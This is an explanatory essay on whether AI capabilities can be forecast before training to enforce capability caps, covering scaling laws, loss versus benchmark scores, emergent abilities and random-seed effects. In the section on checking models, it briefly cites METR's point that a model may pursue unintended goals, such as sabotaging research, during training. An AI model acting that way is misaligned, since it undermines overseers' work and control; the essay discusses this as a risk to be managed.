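# Predicting an AI model's capabilities before training, and what capability caps need from such predictions

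## What a capability limit has to know before training begins

A capability cap forbids anyone to build or keep an AI model above a stated level of ability. Several 2026 proposals come close to this. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear, in one country or worldwide. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for safety standards shared between companies that would draw on how well a model predicts text.

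A capability cap limits what a finished model can do, but it has to govern the decision to start training, which comes months earlier. AI developers cannot work out a model's abilities from its design, because the model acquires them in training. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, noted that frontier models often show abilities that their developers did not foresee. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called this the unexpected capabilities problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists it among the technical obstacles to managing AI risk. Applying a cap before training therefore requires a prediction of what the finished model will be able to do.

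### How developers make a model, and what they measure

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. In pretraining, the first and general stage, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant.

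Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this is where models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Developers may then add software that lets the model use tools, or let it work longer on each question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A forecast of the base model alone would therefore miss much of the capability that a cap is meant to limit.

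Text enters the model as tokens, which are small pieces of words. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) put the training data of leading models at the time at around 15 trillion tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, measured in nats. The penalty is 0 nats for a probability of one, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Loss is the average penalty on text that the model did not see in training, and lower is better.

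A loss of 0.69 nats means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 on average, using the geometric mean. For example, if a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3125, the penalties are 0.22 and 1.16, and their mean is 0.69. The product of the two probabilities is 0.25, and its square root is 0.5. The ordinary average is higher, at 0.56, because the logarithm gives more weight to low probabilities. Some writers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is the same as the loss. Here the perplexity is 2, which is what a model would score if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

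A loss figure means little unless the reader knows what text it was measured on. Cotra and Denain (2026) discuss loss figures for 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR. All the figures come from one fixed set of held-out data that OpenAI took from its own codebase. A different test text would have produced different numbers, and so would a different way of splitting text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

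Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 53,000 of these chips a week. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or a score on some test, to model size, the amount of data or training compute. A downstream task is a test of something people want done, such as answering exam questions or fixing code, rather than predicting text.

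### The argument for needing a forecast

The case that a cap needs advance forecasts is short.

1. A capability cap specifies a level of ability, for instance the ability to discover flaws in computer systems and write code that exploits them.
2. A developer has to decide whether to train a model before the model exists, so at that moment nobody can test it.
3. What the developer does have is a training plan (the size of the model, the data, the compute, the methods for post-training) and a stock of earlier and smaller models.
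4. Therefore someone must predict the model's ability from the plan, or else the developer finds out that the model breaks the cap only once it is there.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The usual response to the argument is to give up the first premise and cap something known in advance, most obviously training compute. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate compute before training from the model's architecture and the amount of data, and has a strong financial incentive to estimate it accurately. Capability tests come too late to serve as a first filter. But compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and each correlation is imperfect. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a compute threshold to select models for closer examination, then use tests of the model itself to determine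 most of what the developer must do.

A cap on compute also relies on a forecast. A legislator who bans training runs above some number of FLOP, because larger ones would supposedly produce dangerous models, is predicting capabilities from compute. That single prediction covers every developer and is made without seeing anyone's training plans, which can make a large difference. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of published models, found that two teams with the same pretraining budget can end up with very different capabilities because post-training varies so much. Caputo notes that frontier AI regulation in several countries was based on the assumption that capabilities are roughly predictable from the scale of pretraining, and that newer methods, such as having models reason at length before they answer, weaken this assumption.

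A further difficulty with the third premise is that the plan may not determine the outcome. This seems to me the more serious one for anyone drafting a cap.

People keep finding ways to improve a model's capabilities after training ends. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) concludes that any measurement of a model's dangerous capabilities in safety testing is a lower bound, since later techniques may raise them. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A forecast used for a capability cap therefore has to allow for techniques that nobody has invented when training begins.

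### Checking before, during and after the run

Another option is to let developers train and enforce the cap on the resulting model. How bad this is depends on when the model is checked.

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that before a large training run, the developer should test weaker models, from previous runs and from experiments leading up to the new one, and try to forecast the results of the planned run. If the forecast is worrying, the developer can delay, change the data or the training methods, or train a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues describe not training dangerous models as the "first line of defence", and they suggest that an outside auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve risky runs. *Certified Safe* (2024) turns this into a licensing procedure. The developer may begin training only with formal approval, which covers the details of the model,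 the timeline, and a breakdown of the compute and data centres. Approval also includes verifying the developer's estimates for checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training.

During the training run, developers can test the partly trained model at intervals and pause if it comes too close to the cap. Having a real model to examine is a large advantage over having only a plan. But developers have already spent some of the money by then, and a test in the middle of pretraining cannot directly show what post-training will add.

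Testing a model after training gives the best evidence of its capabilities, but it comes too late to prevent some of the risks. Testing before public release makes sense for cars and toys, because the danger begins when customers get the product. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that a powerful model can be dangerous earlier. Thieves can steal the finished parameters, and employees can misuse the model inside the company. The model itself may also pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research, even during training. A company can end the risks of public access by withdrawing the model, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but METR describes training as "much less reversible" because the parameters can still be stolen. METR therefore asks companies to forecast capabilities before training and to avoid developing models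 that their safeguards cannot handle.

A cap could require the developer to delete a model that exceeds it, but deletion would not remove copies already outside the developer's control, and the developer would still know how to make another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that has just spent that much has a strong motive to argue that the test was wrong or the cap too strict. It would have much less to lose if the cap stopped it before training, when the model is only a plan.

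### What would count as a good enough forecast

*Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI training, uses the term "predicting training" to mean predicting a property of a model from the setup of its training run, either during the run or, preferably, before it starts. A capability cap needs a forecast of the hazardous ability itself, because a model's abilities can be uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. A forecaster could predict the average score over fifty tests almost exactly and still be far off on the one that measures skill at breaking into computers. Kaplan says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A forecast of overall strength is useful, but it doesn't specify which abilities the model will have. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on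 AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss.

The forecast also needs a known error rate, because "the model will probably stay below the cap" is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell how often such statements have been wrong. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) sets a demanding standard for forecasts. A forecaster must state in advance when an ability will arrive, give calibrated uncertainty (so that a 90% range contains the result nine times in ten), count false alarms on runs where the ability never arrives, and test the method, unchanged, on new cases. The study met this standard for induction heads, a small internal mechanism in language models, with no false alarms in 18 runs that the experimenters had set up so that the ability could not appear. That is encouraging, but with so few runs, the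 true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. The forecasts also relied on an early sign inside the model during training, which a developer does not have before training begins.

Finally, the forecast should rarely be too low. If it is, the result may be an overshoot, a model more capable than the forecast or the cap allowed, with all the problems of a late check. If the forecast is too high, the developer trains a smaller model than necessary, or waits. That slows progress, and the loss may be considerable if the model would have done useful work, but it is mostly recoverable because the developer can test the smaller model, find it weaker than expected, and revise the next forecast. Someone who thinks the hazard is slight will weigh the two errors differently, but also has little reason to want a cap.

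A capability cap needs more from forecasts than accuracy on average. If a developer's forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, and the developer plans every model to land exactly at the cap, about half the models will exceed it. Improvements after training will push more models over the cap, since they raise capabilities and hardly ever lower them. The rate of false alarms also matters, because a forecaster who calls every planned model too dangerous will never underestimate one but will be useless.

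Several kinds of evidence bear on whether anyone can forecast capabilities well. Researchers have fitted scaling laws for loss and task scores, and they disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. They have also run controlled experiments with series of small models and compared models published by many companies. Developers have forecast results for their own models, and outsiders have made dated forecasts that can now be checked against results. The newest evidence is the loss data that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November and December 2026.

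## Why training loss extrapolates better than task scores

Researchers can use a short formula to forecast a large model's loss from small models. Forecasts of its exam scores made this way are wrong more often, although loss and scores both depend on the probabilities that the model assigns to pieces of text.

### The loss law

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this curve to the final losses:

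L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The team fitted the other five numbers and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited amount of text. Doubling the parameters multiplies A/N^α by 0.79, and doubling the data multiplies B/D^β by 0.82, whether the model is small or large. Researchers can therefore measure these proportions on small models and apply them to a large one.

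The team's own large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model:

- N^α = (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 4,870, so A/N^α ≈ 406.4/4,870 ≈ 0.083.
- D^β = (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 2,520, so B/D^β ≈ 410.7/2,520 ≈ 0.163.
- L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

A loss of 1.94 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is about 0.14. Most of this loss is the floor E, which training cannot remove.

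Chinchilla was also a test of the theory. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the same compute would train a better model if it were a quarter of the size and trained on about four times as much text. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, so a small difference in loss can go with a large difference in task scores.

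### How far to trust it

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power law in each of model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. In their fit, doubling the parameters multiplies the whole loss by about 0.95 if data and compute are not the bottleneck. Their formulas had no floor, though they noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

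Both teams found that loss is predictable, but they disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team would increase both by the same factor, a little over three. Hoffmann's team attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for runs of every length, so short runs ended with a higher loss than they could have reached. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's. The trend in the best achievable loss curves slightly as compute grows, so a line fitted to very small models gives somewhat different predictions from one fitted to larger models.

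Hoffmann's constants also needed correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the same formula. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset, and that the original fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values. The table applies each set of constants to Chinchilla and to an imaginary model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

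| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss at 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

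Under the published formula, tripling compute would lower the loss by about as much as the gap between 1.94 and 1.97. For the larger model, the gap is twice as big, and the published constants predict a loss slightly below 1.82. Under the refitted formula, no model could reach that loss, because 1.82 is the floor.

The original error bars did not reveal this. Hoffmann's team reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis with another extraction method and got an interval more than forty times wider than the published one. Both checks still supported the main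 advice to increase parameters and data together.

Fitting existing runs is also easier than predicting new ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) confirms that Hoffmann's formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. When fitted only to the smaller runs, the formula predicted the larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widened.

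Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found much the same with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs gave similar predictions near the data but diverged further out, mainly because their estimates of the floor varied so much. Finding a law also required thorough tuning of the training settings. With 4 random combinations of settings at each model size, they found no law, but with 256 they found an accurate one, which they tested on models of 268 million parameters. The accuracy of a loss forecast therefore depends on the quality of the small experiments behind it, and a developer planning a run far larger than any before should expect larger errors than the fit suggests.

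### From loss to a test score

A multiple-choice exam looks like the easiest kind of ability to forecast, since the model only has to pick one of a few options. The usual way of scoring it starts from the same kind of number as the loss and ends somewhere quite different:

1. The average loss covers every token of the held-out text. An exam question has its own loss, calculated in the same way from the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
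2. Raising e to the power of minus this loss turns it back into the probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model might have written next.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct answer's share among them. This step discards all the probability that the model put on other continuations.
4. Accuracy is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. The exam score is the average over all questions.

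Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how predictability changes along this path in five families of published models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question and each family, they calculated how closely the score tracked training compute across models.

On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting the logarithm to a probability didn't change rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. But after step 3 brought in the probabilities of the wrong options, only 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75, and converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed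 similar patterns.

Averaging over an enormous number of tokens surely helps make loss predictable by smoothing out noise, but Schaeffer and colleagues found the 90% figure for single questions, before any averaging across the exam. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. One model's accuracy on ARC Challenge never rose above chance, even though its loss on the correct answers fell along a smooth, predictable curve as its general loss improved.

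### The trouble with wrong answers

Suppose an exam asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, with carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen as the options. The table shows invented probabilities for these answers from a small model, a medium one, and two possible versions of a large one. Each model's probabilities add up to less than 1 because it also assigns some probability to other continuations.

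| Model | Carbon dioxide (correct) | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Hydrogen | Loss on the correct answer | Correct answer's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Large, version 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Large, version 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1 |

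From the small model to the medium one, the probability of the correct answer doubles, but accuracy stays at zero because the probability of oxygen doubles too. The medium model has learned that the answer is a gas, but not which gas. A forecaster who had seen only these two models could extend the pattern and predict a loss of 0.92 for the large model, which is exactly right in both versions. But the forecaster could not predict whether the large model would answer the question correctly, because that depends on a small difference in the probability of oxygen.

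Real models behave this way too. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) found that right and wrong answers to 74 multiple-choice tasks both became more probable as models grew. They had expected wrong answers to become less probable. Accuracy rose when the two probabilities began to diverge. Schaeffer's team found that the two tend to rise together, but only loosely. For a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude.

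Averaging over a whole exam does not fix this. Averaging partly cancels ordinary measurement errors, but when probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct answer. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the options' probabilities, is hardly better than accuracy because it also depends on how probability is divided among the wrong options. A forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, and Schaeffer's team leave open whether anyone can do that.

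This is strong evidence about why multiple-choice scores are erratic, but correlation among existing models only indirectly measures how well scores can be forecast. The largest models in the study had 13 billion parameters. The explanation also doesn't carry over directly to tasks such as fixing code, which have no list of wrong options and have their own problems with all-or-nothing scoring.

### When equal loss means equal ability

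If accuracy is hard to predict from compute, a forecaster could try to predict it from loss. This works only if models with the same loss have roughly the same abilities. There is good evidence that this holds for models trained on the same data.

Xia and colleagues studied saved versions of OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Small and large models with the same perplexity had similar average accuracy on the 74 tasks, but their accuracy differed at equal compute. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same English and Chinese text. Across 12 tests, including reading comprehension and mathematics, models with equal loss performed similarly, whether they were large models early in training or smaller ones trained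 on more text.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one factor at a time, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. Model size and training settings hardly affected the relation between general loss and loss on test answers. Replacing the Llama design with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, also made little difference, but changing the training data shifted the whole curve relating the two losses.

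The table shows their results for models with about 420 million parameters, after training on about 8 billion tokens. General loss is the average over five collections of text, and test loss is the average loss on the correct answers in five benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama: general loss | Llama: test loss | Mamba: general loss | Mamba: test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
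| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 3.41 | 4.68 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The Llama models trained on educational pages and on general web pages have the same general loss, 3.58, but the one trained on educational pages does much better on the tests. The Pile model has the lowest general loss, so ranking by that loss would put it first, but it does far worse on the tests than the model trained on educational pages.

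Average loss does not show which kinds of text a model predicts well. Suppose a held-out text is half news and half computer code. One model has a loss of 1.5 on the news and 2.5 on the code, and another has the reverse. Both average 2.0, but only the second is likely to program well. When the training data is fixed, models tend to improve on different kinds of text together, so the average is a good guide to the loss on each kind. This can stop being true when the data changes, and developers change their data all the time because better data makes better models.

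Lourie and colleagues call the link between loss and ability the perplexity–capability correspondence, and say that changing the data breaks it. Their own evidence for the correspondence is modest. They compared two ways of arranging the layers in small models and found that accuracy on several easy tests followed the same curve against loss for both. They rely on Mayilvahanan's results for the general claim.

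Even models trained on identical data can have the same loss but perform differently on tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, a 2022 study of implicit bias in language models, compared models with equal loss on artificial text. The larger models did 2.0% to 6.9% better, depending on the dataset, when tested by training a simple classifier on their internal representations.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. For a 1-billion-parameter model with a long training run, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss after pretraining. A weight decay of 0.3 gave a higher loss, but that model did better on reasoning tasks after further training.

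The experimenters in both studies trained their models further before measuring ability, whereas Xia, Du and Mayilvahanan tested theirs straight after pretraining. The correspondence may therefore be fairly reliable for base models and weaker for the finished products that a cap covers.

### Knowing which ability goes with which loss

There is decent evidence that loss determines ability among base models trained on the same data. But people know which ability goes with which loss only for losses that models have already reached.

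In Du's experiments, scores on eight of the 12 tests improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, every model performed at the level of random guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so loss determined ability on these tests as well. But a forecaster who had only models with losses of 2.3 or higher would have seen only random guessing on those four. The forecaster could have used Hoffmann's formula to estimate how much compute would bring the loss down to 2.0, but not to predict that a model at 2.0 would be able to do some of the mathematics.

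Du and colleagues know how models perform at a loss of 2.0 because they trained models that far and tested them. To predict performance at a loss lower than any model has reached, a two-stage forecast has to extend the curve beyond its last point. That is reasonable for an ability that has been improving steadily, but close to guesswork for one that has not yet appeared.

The first claim is still useful without the second. Lourie's team want to know which of two designs is better, so they only need to find out which one reaches a given loss with less compute. A regulator could use the claim similarly. If a company has already tested a base model thoroughly and plans another on the same data with the same expected loss, the new base model should have similar abilities even if its size is different. The company would still have to account for any change in post-training. A regulator can't make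 this comparison for a run meant to reach a record low loss, and a cap is mainly for those runs.

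## Sudden jumps in ability and the dispute over whether they are real

On four of Du's tests, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Researchers call it emergence when an ability missing from smaller models appears in larger ones, seemingly without warning. Whether emergence is real matters for a capability cap because, if it is, a developer who had tested only small models would see no sign of a hazardous ability until a large model had it.

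### The claim of 2022

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that loss falls smoothly as models grow, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. One of their examples was three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

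They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. Loss is an average over a huge range of text, and addition is a tiny part of it, so skill at addition can change quickly while the average barely moves. They warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way. Developers might also not notice an ability until somebody happened to give the model the right input.

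Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*: an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They collected dozens of examples from published results, including these three.

| Task | Model family | Parameters when the score left chance | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
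| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Experts can easily misread a model's failure. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the reason. But the largest version of PaLM, which had the same basic design, could do the task.

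Whether a model has an ability also depends on more than its size. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, but GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. A regulator therefore could not determine a safe model size from a table like the one above.

Wei's team already knew the main objection to their claim. For six of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it fell even among small models whose scores stayed flat, so these models were making some progress that the scores didn't show. But the team noted that this did not explain the jumps or help predict the scale at which they would occur.

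### How a harsh score creates a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned the objection into a theory with testable predictions. If loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, then the probability p of getting a token right, which is e^(−loss), rises smoothly too. But many tests give a point only if the whole answer matches exactly. If the answer has n tokens and the errors are independent, the model's expected score is p^n.

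The table applies this formula to answers of 5 and 30 tokens.

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens in 30 | Score on 5-token answers | Score on 30-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 6.0 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 3.0 | 59% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 77% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 95% | 74% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 6 to 0.3, but the model goes from almost never matching the long answers exactly to usually matching them.

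Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent. If a model makes most of its errors in a few answers, it will score higher than the formula predicts. For example, a model that gets nine answers in ten completely right, and every token of the tenth wrong, has a per-token accuracy of 90%. Its exact-match score is also 90%, but the formula predicts 4%.

They tested the theory on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match scores jumped when the answers were four or five digits long. They then rescored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, and the jump became a smooth improvement. They also made the test much longer, which showed that even the smallest models were sometimes exactly right. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

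For other companies' models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. Of the 39 scoring methods they examined in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence. Two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases of emergence Wei had labelled by hand. Google's LaMDA models had jumped in multiple-choice accuracy on some tasks, but the jumps disappeared when the team used the Brier score on those tasks instead.

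The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. Small networks that compress and restore images made steadily smaller errors as their size increased. But when the researchers counted only the images restored to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

The arithmetic and image experiments are convincing evidence that a harsh score can create a jump. The 92% figure is weaker evidence, because it would mean little if BIG-Bench scored most of its tasks by those two methods anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues argue only that some reported cases of emergence were products of the analysis, and they explicitly do not rule out real emergence.

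### Jumps that remain under a gentler score

Du and colleagues checked whether their own thresholds would disappear in the same way. They rescored two of the four tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, using the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. This measure has no cut-off, but it still stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose.

The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but it can improve without a model learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it is not, which averages 1.5 if the correct answers are spread evenly. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75 on every question, half the first model's average, although neither uses any knowledge of the subject. Before the threshold, Du's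 models never did better than 0.75. This casts some doubt on the LaMDA result too, since a smooth Brier curve can include improvement that comes only from spreading probability more evenly.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that jumps remained on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they scored the probability of the correct answer.

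Du's team then redefined an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. Like any loss measurement, the threshold depends on the text used and on how that text is split into tokens, so another company could not simply adopt the figure of 2.2.

These results are compatible with much of what Schaeffer found. As in the photosynthesis example, the loss on the correct answer can improve while the model still cannot distinguish that answer from the wrong ones. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the improved loss or the ability to distinguish the answers should count as the capability, and for a cap it is surely the ability to distinguish them. In October 2026, Lourie and colleagues concluded from the evidence that carefully chosen scores can reduce the irregularity of task performance but not eliminate it.

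### The same training plan can give different abilities

A training run involves chance, because a number called the random seed determines the parameters' starting values and the order of the training data. Scaling studies usually train one model of each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of each size with different seeds.

In one experiment, researchers taught very small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 models of each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or a fairly smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

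There was also a real threshold size below which no run succeeded. Just above it, some runs succeeded but most still failed, so a developer who trained only one model at that size would probably conclude, wrongly, that it was too small for the task.

Harsh scoring does not explain the two groups, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored the models by the loss on the worst token of each answer, a measure that changes continuously.

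They found something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of language models published by Alibaba. Training such models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset the upper layers 80 times with different seeds and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, the half-billion-parameter models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25% or more, the level of guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around 25% or higher. The smaller models also formed separate groups in their loss on MMLU answers, but their training loss formed a single smooth cluster.

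Two details make this experiment less alarming. The models that scored near zero failed because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split mostly reflects whether a model learned the format rather than what it knew. The experiment also reset part of a trained model, which only approximates training it again.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second problem by using published models from the Pythia family. The family includes ten copies of each of the five sizes studied, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from scratch with a different seed. In one task, the model had to supply the next number in a sequence that had begun to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten copies with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million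 learned it, but at different points in training.

In a language model, components called attention heads determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position. Baherwani and colleagues compared saved versions of a model from just before and just after the jump. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement, which shows that the change took place inside the model. The change was also visible without harsh scoring, because the probability of the single correct token rose sharply from one saved version to the next.

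If two training runs of the same plan can differ in whether the model gains an ability, the best possible forecast from the plan is a probability. Suppose that 30% of runs would produce a model that scores 80 on some hazardous task, and the rest would produce one that scores 0. The average score would be 24, which no actual model would get. If several companies trained five such models between them, the chance that at least one would have the ability is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Measuring the 30% directly would require paying for the large run many times.

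It is unclear how much this matters for frontier models. In these experiments, chance had its largest effect over a limited range of sizes, and larger models usually succeeded more reliably. Chance is therefore less of a concern for abilities that current models have had for a while. But a cap mostly concerns abilities that the newest models are only beginning to acquire, where chance would matter most. All the studies with many seeds used models that are tiny by current standards, because repeating a frontier run even ten times would cost far too much.

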